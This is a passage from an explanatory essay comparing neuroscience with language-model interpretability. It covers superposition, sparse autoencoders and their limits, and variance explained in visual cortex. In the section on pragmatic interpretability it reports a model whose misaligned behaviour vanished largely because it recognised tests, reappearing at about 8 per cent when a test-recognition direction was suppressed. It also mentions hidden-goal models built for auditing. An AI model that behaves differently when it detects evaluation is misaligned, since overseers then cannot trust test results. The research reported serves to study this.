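Recordings of neural activity can narrow down the possibilities that a wiring diagram leaves open. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out how many recordings this takes. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network that had the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. The connections were often not enough to determine the teacher's activity, but recording a small subset of its neurons could provide the missing information. The theory can also suggest which neurons are most worth recording.

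The number of neurons that researchers need to record depends on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns that make it up), not the size of the network. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimated the dimensionality at about 30 for the worm, hundreds for the zebrafish and between 10,000 and a million for the mouse. These estimates grow as researchers record more neurons. If they are even roughly right, recording a modest share of the neurons could be enough in small animals, but the mouse would require recording far more neurons. The theory also assumes that the researcher has the right kind of equation for each neuron, which may not be true for a real brain.

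The task is harder without a connectome. In *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, Arani (2019) tried to reconstruct what a digit-recognition network does from recordings of some of its units. Using many recordings, each of a small random group of units, worked surprisingly well. Arani used "reverse engineering" to mean copying the relation between inputs and outputs, which can succeed without explaining how the network works.

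*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes using the wiring to narrow down which neurons could influence one another, then stimulating chosen neurons with light to measure how strongly they do. In its model of the fly's brain, activity divides into many small circuits that barely affect each other. Only experiments that stimulate neurons can establish whether real brains work this way. If they do, researchers could study one circuit at a time.

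### The years between map and test

In the worm, 37 years passed between the connectome and the first systematic test of how signals travel through it. In the fly, there was almost no delay. The simulation appeared in the same issue of *Nature* as the connectome, with most of its experimental tests already done, and recordings supported Seung's prediction within about a year. If the delay is counted from 2018, when the microscope images became public, it is about six years for the simulation. The mouse data are too recent for a comparison.

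The worm's map was also tested on a harder question. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly thousands of pairs of neurons influence each other, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short pathways from the senses to the muscles. The worm's wiring also did better than chance at the easier task of predicting which pairs would respond more strongly. Fly researchers already knew much of the feeding and motion circuits, so some of their successes only reproduced what they knew. The predictions about Ir94e and DNb08 are better evidence because they were new.

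The worm's delay came partly from a lack of tools. In 1986 nobody could activate a chosen neuron with light while watching the rest of the worm's head. Fly researchers could already manipulate single cell types when their map arrived, and only because of this could they quickly test new ideas from the map. Size cannot explain the worm's delay, since the fly's brain has about 400 times as many neurons.

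## Sparse autoencoders and the attempt to undo superposition

Unlike the worm researchers, people who study language models have never had to wait for tools to test a wiring diagram. But in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), Anthropic reported that single neurons had no consistent relationship to what a model did, so researchers who could see the whole network still did not know which parts to describe.

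### Neurons with several meanings

One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page). Image networks also have polysemantic neurons like this, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. But image networks also have many neurons with one clear meaning, like the curve detectors, and such neurons seemed rare in language models.

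Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, measured the problem in a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. A team member rated how well a single explanation fitted each unit, without knowing whether it was a neuron or one of the alternatives the team had devised. The rater looked at text that activated the unit weakly as well as strongly, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at their strongest responses. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not even guess what it represented. The effects of ablating such a neuron are also hard to interpret, since ablation may disturb several unrelated things at once. Most researchers working on language models stopped trying to read them neuron by neuron, though some reconsidered that decision in 2026.

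### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed it happening in networks small enough to draw, though others had suggested it earlier. The paper starts from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction. If a layer has two units, its activity at any moment is a point on a plane, and the feature "this text is in Korean" might correspond to movement towards the upper right. Two features at right angles do not affect each other, but a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, and a layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512. In superposition, a network represents more features than this by letting their directions overlap.

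The toy network takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of the table W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the same table with rows and columns swapped, measures how far h points along each direction. Adding b shifts the results up or down, and ReLU then sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ as close to x as possible.

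Elhage and colleagues gave such a network two units and five equally important features, each present 5 per cent of the time. The five directions spread out into a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. Before b and ReLU are applied, the readings for the five features come out as follows:

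| Features present | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 | Reading for 4 | Reading for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With only feature 1 present, the network also gives faint readings for features 2 and 5, which are absent. This is called interference. ReLU removes the negative readings, and setting b to −0.31 removes the faint positive ones. That lowers the correct reading to 0.69, but longer direction vectors can make up for it. Interference is worse when features 1 and 3 are both present. Each nearly cancels the other's reading, and the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent.

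The arrangement works because such clashes are rare. If each of the five features is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only about 2 per cent of inputs, compared with 81 per cent if each is present half the time. When Elhage and colleagues made the features common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three, so it no longer used superposition.

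Many properties of text are rare. For instance, only 0.13 per cent of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data were in Arabic script. A layer with hundreds or thousands of units also has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. So it is plausible that language models store features this way, which would explain why their neurons are hard to read. If the two units of the pentagon were neurons, and feature 1 lay along the first, that neuron would activate for features 1, 2 and 5. But the toy networks were tiny and learned from artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results would apply to real networks.

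### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition by allowing very few neurons to be active at a time, but found that the neurons could still have several meanings. Suppose that a single on-or-off neuron has to help predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different right answer. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model gets A right but splits its prediction evenly among three answers the rest of the time, so its average error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model splits its prediction between two answers in every situation, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because this error is lower, training favours the neuron with two meanings.

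The team turned instead to taking apart the activations of a finished model with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Gorton later used to find the missing curve detectors. It has two stages. An encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from those values. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the encoder calculates the value of feature i as

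fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ),

where the weights eᵢ determine which pattern of activations the feature responds to and cᵢ sets how strong the pattern must be. The decoder's reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i and b is a fixed starting point. Training minimises the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x from a large number of features with no particular meaning. The penalty includes the length |dᵢ| because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce it by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ to compensate.

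In the pentagon example, most activations lie along one of five lines running out from the centre, because usually no more than one feature is present. Five features pointing along those lines give the sparsest accurate description of the data, so an autoencoder with enough training should find them even though the layer has only two units. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary. They do not specify the features in advance, and they have to work out afterwards what each one means. Training also does not depend on what the model does with the activations, so researchers can use a feature's effect on the model's output as a separate check on their interpretation of it.

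The method came from neuroscience. In 1996 and 1997, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that sparse coding, which represents each input with a small number of active elements, could explain the receptive fields of the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in visual cortex. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which appeared a few weeks before Bricken and colleagues' paper, describes the search for a network's features as equivalent to the problem that Olshausen and Field had studied. However, Olshausen and Field treated neurons as the few active elements that explain an image, whereas interpretability researchers look for a few active elements that explain the activity of the neurons themselves.

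### From 4,096 features to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from the one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. Features had a median score of 12 in the blinded ratings, where a score above 8 meant that a unit was quite interpretable.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 81 per cent of the tokens that activated it at all, and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron played the same role. When the team looked at the 20 inputs that most activated each neuron, they found Arabic only once. A second transformer, trained from different starting weights, yielded a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first feature.

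The dictionaries also contained features that nobody had been looking for. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team decoded the strings that activated it and found that they contained readable text. The team calls this division of one feature into several "feature splitting". Splitting makes a feature count hard to interpret, because a bigger dictionary may contain finer divisions of the same things as well as new ones.

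Anthropic said in October 2023 that the main obstacle to interpreting large language models now felt like "engineering rather than science". Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on pictures of the bridge as well as text about it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another feature seemed to represent addition in computer code. When the team strongly activated it while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model's output described the function as adding the numbers and gave the answer 3.

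Many features in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest, 65 per cent were dead. That dictionary was also incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, and the team estimated that a dictionary would need roughly a billion live features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

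A month later Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described a dictionary of 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens, for OpenAI's GPT-4. They replaced the penalty for using features with a simpler rule, TopK, which keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. With this and other changes, only 7 per cent of the features were dead.

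Gao and colleagues also warned that features can look easier to explain than they are. Earlier researchers had found a feature that was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Describing it as active on every use of "stop" still earned a high score, because the scoring gave too little weight to false positives. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, where features are more specific.

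### Whether the features belong to the model

If autoencoders find the features a model really uses, two of them trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder weights and their decoder directions were both closely aligned.

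In the language model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features had good explanations. One, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had no counterpart in the other dictionary. Autoencoders trained with the older penalty on feature activity shared more features with each other than TopK ones did, but overlap fell as dictionaries grew. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity but should not be taken for a complete list of the features the model uses.

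Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offered a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but GPT-2 is far smaller than Llama, the dictionaries were also smaller, and the test compared only decoder directions.

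The reconstruction depended mostly on the features that kept reappearing. When the team removed some of them, it became much less accurate, whereas removing four times as many unstable features made little difference. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. As a group, they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. Fel and colleagues had found something similar with curve detectors. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, the region may be a real property of the model even where the individual features are not.

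In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the scores researchers use to judge features. They took Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, erasing what the models had learned. They then trained autoencoders on both the randomized and the original models. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature and used it to judge whether marks on pieces of text correctly showed where the feature had been active.

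In many cases, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every word got a new random code each time it occurred. Random networks may score well because text is full of sparse patterns, such as the presence of a particular word, and the networks pass many of these on. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 and could tell their trained model from a scrambled one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap between trained and random networks in small models, but it narrowed as the models got larger.

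The result is stronger evidence against the standard scores than against the features. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. In random networks, most features in every layer responded to only one or a few words. The scores missed this difference, so anyone who had relied on them to show that a dictionary captured what a model had learned needed better evidence.

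Researchers can check a dictionary against the right answer by generating data from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this and found that autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's real activations, so the figure does not transfer directly.

### Practical tests

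In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders, though imperfect, could help detect harmful intent in user prompts. They compared them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. According to a summary, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the team cared most about performance on prompts unlike those in the training data, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). The linear probes did better. The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier built from a few understandable features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. The probes also needed little compute, and the team made further basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

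*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a broader comparison of autoencoders with ordinary methods, across many datasets and under difficult conditions meant to favour autoencoders. Autoencoders won on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The team also found that simpler methods could spot mislabelled data and misleading correlations, tasks at which autoencoders had seemed good. The team's post on the results, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that newer autoencoders reconstruct activations better without being clearly more useful in practice.

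Some readers thought the comparison was unfair. One commenter on the post pointed out that the team had used the same layer of the model for every task. A concept might take only a few features to express in one layer but many in another, and using the wrong layer would hurt an autoencoder much more than a probe. The commenter also argued that the results matter little to anyone who wants autoencoders only to find things they did not know to look for.

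Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that last point in a position paper. A probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher must already know which concept to look for, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels. They argue that autoencoders can be poor tools for acting on known concepts and still be very good for discovering unknown ones. The base64 feature fits this description. Their defence is convincing, but it sets a much lower standard than researchers did in 2023, when they hoped for a complete set of parts from which to explain a model. A tool for suggesting ideas does not have to be complete or even stable.

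### The pragmatic and ambitious visions

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on practical safety problems instead. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own. The obstacles it listed included features spread across several layers, models that compensate when researchers remove a part, and persistent reconstruction errors. It still described full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and did not claim that others should stop.

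The team's main proposal was to judge research by proxy tasks, which are concrete problems with a measurable result. One example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders had not produced a better one, despite extensive work on them, and the method did not require a deep understanding of the model.

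Researchers can also test understanding with proxy tasks. For example, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. Sparse autoencoders were useful for this task, and DeepMind's team still considered them a powerful tool for discovery.

Leo Gao, who had led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary and on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself rather than OpenAI. He compared full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program instead of guessing from its output. He also expected future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. If nobody knows why a safety method works, it may fail without warning, and understanding it gives people a better chance of foreseeing the failure.

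Gao disagreed that ambitious work lacks good feedback. Researchers can write an explanation of when each feature is active, replace the real activations with those the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model performs. For circuits they can use causal scrubbing, the check that Nanda had proposed for curve detectors. On the strongest measures of this kind, every existing method scores exactly zero. Gao saw this as a reason to work up from weaker measures to stronger ones. As evidence of progress, he noted that a well-known 2022 circuit in an ordinary language model involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team could now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

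Gao acknowledged that the comparison is weakened because the simpler circuits come from his team's weight-sparse models, not from an ordinary one. A commenter doubted that the goal was possible at all, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person could hold all of it in mind. Answering even one question completely would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might change the answer. Lillicrap and Kording had raised a similar doubt in 2019.

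### What access did for the pace

All this happened quickly. Elhage and colleagues published the toy models in September 2022. Researchers extracted features from a small transformer 13 months later and from a commercial model within another eight months. By early 2025, other groups had questioned the features' stability and practical value, as well as the scores used to judge them. Neuroscience took roughly 15 years to move from studying single cells to studying populations of them.

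Some of those tests did not depend on full access, since a neuroscientist could also analyse one good recording many times with different random seeds. But nobody can randomise every connection in an animal's brain and record from it again, as Heap and colleagues did with their transformers, or set one direction in a population's activity to a chosen value and observe what the animal does next.

Access to the weights helped much less in settling what the unit should be. The weights and activations are the same numbers whether researchers divide them into 512 neurons, 4,096 features or the continuous blocks that Fel and colleagues used for curves, and nothing in the numbers shows which division is right. Researchers have to choose a standard for comparing units, and for a time many chose one that was easy to calculate. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving the balance between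 reconstruction and sparsity. It later thought it had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether autoencoders could make any activation interpretable. Over almost the same period, the largest dictionary that Anthropic studied in detail grew from 4,096 features to 34 million, so by coverage alone, those months would rank among the fastest in the field's history.

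## How much activity stays unexplained in language models and in visual cortex

The number of features in a dictionary is a poor measure of how much of a model's activity they capture. Researchers measure that with variance explained, which neuroscientists also use to score models of visual cortex. The two fields' scores may not be directly comparable, even though they use the same measure.

### How the score works

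Variance explained compares a model's squared errors with those of a model that always guesses the average. Suppose a unit's activations on four inputs are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a model predicts 4, 4, 6 and 6. The average is 5, and guessing 5 every time gives squared errors of 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The model's squared errors are 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. Its score is

1 − 8/20 = 0.6,

so it explains 60 per cent of the variance.

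Neuroscientists often report a correlation instead of the variance explained. In this example the correlation is 0.89. Its square is 0.80, which is higher than the variance explained, 0.6, because a correlation ignores scale. The predictions vary too little, and stretching them to 3, 3, 7 and 7 would raise the variance explained to 0.80. A squared correlation is therefore the share of variance that a set of predictions would explain after the best rescaling.

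Scores for models of brain recordings need a further correction, because a cell's response to the same stimulus varies from one trial to the next. Even a perfect model of how the cell responds to the stimulus could not predict that variation. Neuroscientists repeat the stimulus, estimate how much of the variance is repeatable, and score the model on that part alone, which they call the explainable variance. If half the variance is repeatable, a model that explains 20 per cent of the total explains 40 per cent of the explainable variance. Artificial networks don't have this trial-to-trial noise, so their scores don't need the correction.

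### The 15 per cent estimate for V1

In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who had developed the sparse coding account of simple cells, estimated that as much as 85 per cent of V1's function was still unexplained. They calculated the explained share by multiplying the fraction of V1's cells that physiologists had properly sampled by the fraction of those cells' variance that models could explain during natural vision.

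In his 2004 slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimated that physiologists missed 5 to 10 per cent of V1 cells because the cells' impulses were too small to detect, another 5 to 10 per cent because the cells did not respond to the stimuli, and 50 to 60 per cent because the cells rarely fired. Allowing for overlap between these groups, he considered 40 per cent a generous estimate of the share that physiologists had adequately sampled.

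Cells that rarely fire matter most to this estimate. A physiologist searching with a single electrode tends to find active cells, but calculations of the brain's energy use suggest that the average cortical cell fires only about once a second. In one of Olshausen's examples, firing rates follow an exponential distribution with that average. A physiologist who noticed only cells firing faster than once a second would then miss about 63 per cent of the cells.

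The second share is how much of V1 cells' responses to natural scenes models can predict. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini et al., 2005), a review to which Olshausen contributed, gives 30 to 40 per cent for the models of the time. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 12 to 16 per cent, or roughly 15. The result depends on how one treats noise. Jack Gallant's group had explained about 40 per cent of the explainable variance with one model, but only about 20 per cent of the total variance with another. Using the lower figure would have cut the estimate to 8 per cent.

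The estimate also treats the unsampled cells as not understood. If they work like the sampled ones, the figure is closer to 30 or 40 per cent. The review's contributors also disagreed about the modelling. Nobody seemed to have built a model with most of the known mechanisms and tested it on natural video, so the low scores might partly have reflected unfinished work. Olshausen was less hopeful because the models missed some bursts of activity completely, whereas models of the thalamus predicted nearly every burst and were mostly wrong only about its size.

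A later survey by the Allen Institute (2019) supported his worry that the textbook account rested on unrepresentative cells. It reported that fewer than 10 per cent of nearly 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual system behaved as scientists had expected. However, mice may differ from the cats and monkeys on which physiologists based much of that account.

### Deep-network models of mouse visual cortex

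Neuroscientists now get their best predictions of activity in visual cortex from deep networks trained directly on recordings. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025) trained one on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video, recorded from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. A shared core turns the video into 512 features at each location. A final stage predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted combination of the features at one location. The model also receives the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed.

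To model a new mouse, the team kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts. They did this for the mouse whose cubic millimetre of cortex other researchers later mapped. On new videos, the median noise-corrected correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across recording sessions. Models trained on one session alone reached 0.48 to 0.65. Squaring these figures shows that, for the typical neuron, models with the shared core explained at most 34 to 58 per cent of the explainable variance, and models without it at most 23 to 42 per cent.

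The model also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli absent from its training data, such as flashing dots and drifting stripes. For the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest orientation tuning, its estimate of the preferred angle was typically within about 4 degrees of the angle measured in the mouse. Its predictions were about as good for higher visual areas as for V1. In 2005, by contrast, Gallant's models explained about 40 per cent of the explainable variance in V1 but about 10 per cent in V4.

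Comparing these results with the 40 per cent from 2005 may understate twenty years of progress, because physiologists obtained the older figure by recording from single cells, whereas Wang and colleagues had to predict thousands of cells at once, in a different set of experiments. Their design was 25 to 46 per cent more accurate than the previous best model of this kind for mice, on the data used for that model. They attribute most of the improvement to having much more training data, so better prediction does not necessarily reflect a better theory of what V1 does.

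### What autoencoders leave out

The figures for language models look higher. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and each explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in that layer's activity. The share explained depends on how varied the text is. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on text from a single domain explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's general-purpose set for its Gemma 2 models.

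A second test measures whether the reconstruction preserves what the model needs. Researchers put the reconstruction in place of the real activations, let the model continue, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report the result as the fraction of loss recovered, which *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) bases on three measurements. If L is the model's normal loss, Lᵣ its loss with the reconstruction and L₀ its loss with the activations set to zero, the fraction is

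(L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L).

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports between 98.2 and 99.7 per cent for autoencoders trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B.

These scores are less impressive than they look, partly because they compare the reconstruction with setting the layer to zero, which can raise the loss enormously. Suppose the loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with the layer at zero, and is 2.3 with the reconstruction. The fraction recovered is 97 per cent, but an increase of 0.3 can be as large as the improvement from much of a model's training. In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured the increase in terms of training compute. When they passed GPT-4's activations through their dictionary of 16 million features, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth as much compute.

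The autoencoders in *Diminishing Returns* also used roughly 1,000 to 2,000 active features per token. An activation in Gemma 2 2B's main stream has only 2,304 numbers, so a description with 2,000 parts is hardly shorter than the original. The percentage of loss recovered also barely depends on the amount of training data. One autoencoder recovered 99.5 per cent, and another trained on 100 times as much data recovered 99.7 per cent.

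In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders for every layer of five models with up to 27 billion parameters from Gemma 3, Google DeepMind's newer model family. They fine-tuned a few of the autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

### Dark matter

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of the activity that autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used 150,000 of these to fit linear formulas that predict an autoencoder's error from the original activation, and tested the formulas on the rest.

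The formulas explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the size of the error and 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error itself, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation. One likely reason is that dictionaries lack some features. If a missing feature is a direction in the activations, its contribution ends up in the error, and a linear formula can recover it.

Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, and linear formulas could predict a smaller share of those errors. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features was fixed. For example, suppose a small dictionary leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, and half of that is linearly predictable. If a larger dictionary leaves 20 per cent unexplained and the unpredictable part stays at 15 per cent of the variance, only a quarter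 of the error is now predictable. The whole reduction comes from features that the small dictionary missed.

Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well and found features that were harder to interpret. Yet both parts harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size. Choosing better feature values for each activation, instead of relying on the encoder, reduced the unpredictable part only slightly. Using features from earlier layers reduced it more. Larger dictionaries had high error on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones.

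Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, offer a possible reason why some error persists. They started from a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted at one layer of GPT-4. For a fixed number of active features, the error L of a dictionary with n features is

L = A n^(−α) + B.

A and α determine how the error falls as the dictionary grows, and B is the error that remains however large the dictionary gets. Zaher and colleagues studied 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders across all 68 layers of two models and found that the rate of improvement varied between layers. The shape of the activations predicted this rate better than layer depth did.

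They then trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces to separate the effects of dimension and curvature. Error fell more slowly on surfaces with more dimensions, and more error remained at the largest dictionary size on more curved surfaces. Sparse autoencoders build activations from straight directions, which are a poor fit for curved structures such as the loop that Fel and colleagues found for curve detectors. Only a few layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate B, so the evidence for a permanent floor in language models is weaker than the evidence about how fast error falls. If the explanation is right, larger dictionaries will not be enough, and researchers will need a different kind of feature.

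### Why the percentages measure different things

The figures of 65 per cent for Claude and 34 to 58 per cent for mouse cortex come from different tasks, so they don't show that researchers understand Claude better. The cortical model has to predict activity mainly from what the mouse sees. That task is trivial for an artificial network, because researchers can just run the network. An autoencoder instead starts with the activity and has to compress it. Its score is meaningful only alongside the number of features it uses, because with no limit on them it could copy its input.

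Neuroscience has a result closer to the autoencoder's task. Olshausen's slides cite a 1996 experiment in which the ongoing activity of the surrounding population could account for 80 per cent of the variance in a single V1 cell's response, about twice what models could explain from the stimulus. Even this task was harder than an autoencoder's, because an autoencoder is given the same activations it has to reconstruct.

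Interpretability researchers can also make their task more like the neuroscientists' by training a transcoder, which uses a few active features to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders with autoencoders on a network designed to have a known correct dictionary. Each output of its layer of neurons combined only a few of 8,192 fixed directions. The transcoder did better on every measure in every configuration. An autoencoder only has to find a compact code for the output, while a transcoder must also learn what in the input activates each feature. The harder task seems to have produced better features here, but the network was built for this purpose, and ordinary models may differ.

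### Predicting activity from a description people can read

A fairer comparison would measure how well a description that people can read predicts activity from the input. The standard model of V1 can be tested this way because it describes, in a few equations, where in the visual field a cell responds, which angles and sizes of pattern excite it, and how nearby activity scales its response. In 2005, models of roughly this kind explained about 40 per cent of the explainable variance in V1.

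Researchers can explain more of the activity in very small artificial networks. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, simple formulas explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in most neurons. To measure how much of a large language model's activity written explanations account for, a researcher would have to predict each feature's value from its explanation, then use the predicted values to rebuild the activations. Both steps introduce errors. If a dictionary of features captured 65 per cent of the variance and its explanations preserved half of that, the explanations would account for about a third of the variance.

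Researchers have scored explanations one unit at a time, as the company Goodfire did for single neurons in 2026. But every method still scored zero in December 2025 on the strictest test Leo Gao described. Neuroscientists may therefore have a better human-readable account of V1 than anyone has of a typical layer in a large language model, even though they have far less access. But V1 is an easy case, because it is close to the eye and its cells respond to fairly simple patterns. V4 may be a better match for a language model's middle layers, and the 2005 figure for V4 was about 10 per cent.

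### Whether a predictive network explains the cortex

Nobody has described what the core of Wang and colleagues' model computes, so the model would fail a test of readability, but it could still help researchers reach an explanation. They can run unlimited experiments on it, even after slicing up the tissue whose activity it was trained to predict, and then check the most interesting results in other animals. The model also learned something about how the cortex is organised, although it received no anatomical data in training. Using the weights it assigned to each neuron, the team could identify the neuron's visual area 68 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance for four areas, and its anatomical cell type 32 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent by chance for 11 types.

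But accurate predictions do not show that the model works as the cortex does. When the team added an attention mechanism to the part of the core that handles sequences over time, the new version was about as accurate as the original on the full training data. At most one of the two designs can match the cortex in that respect, and their scores give no reason to prefer either. Carandini and colleagues warned in 2005 that models fitted this flexibly may spread a cell's receptive field across so many numbers that researchers cannot interpret it directly. For now, Wang and colleagues' model is opaque, as the cortex is, but much easier to experiment on. Anything researchers learn from its internals remains a hypothesis about the mouse cortex until they test it in live animals.

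Researchers may not always have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 study that compared two ways of representing word meanings as lists of numbers, one with sparse coding and one without. The two predicted fMRI signals and people's behaviour about equally well, but sparse coding raised precision on a test of how interpretable the numbers were from 46 per cent to 92 per cent. Wang and colleagues selected their design for predictive accuracy and did not test how much accuracy an interpretable version would lose.

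## Attribution graphs and the difficulty of scale

Even features that captured all of a model's activity would not show how the model reaches an answer. To explain that, researchers have to trace a circuit. In 2022 they did this for one kind of sentence in a small, old model. By 2025 they were tracing parts of the computation in one of Anthropic's commercial models.

### The circuit that picks a name

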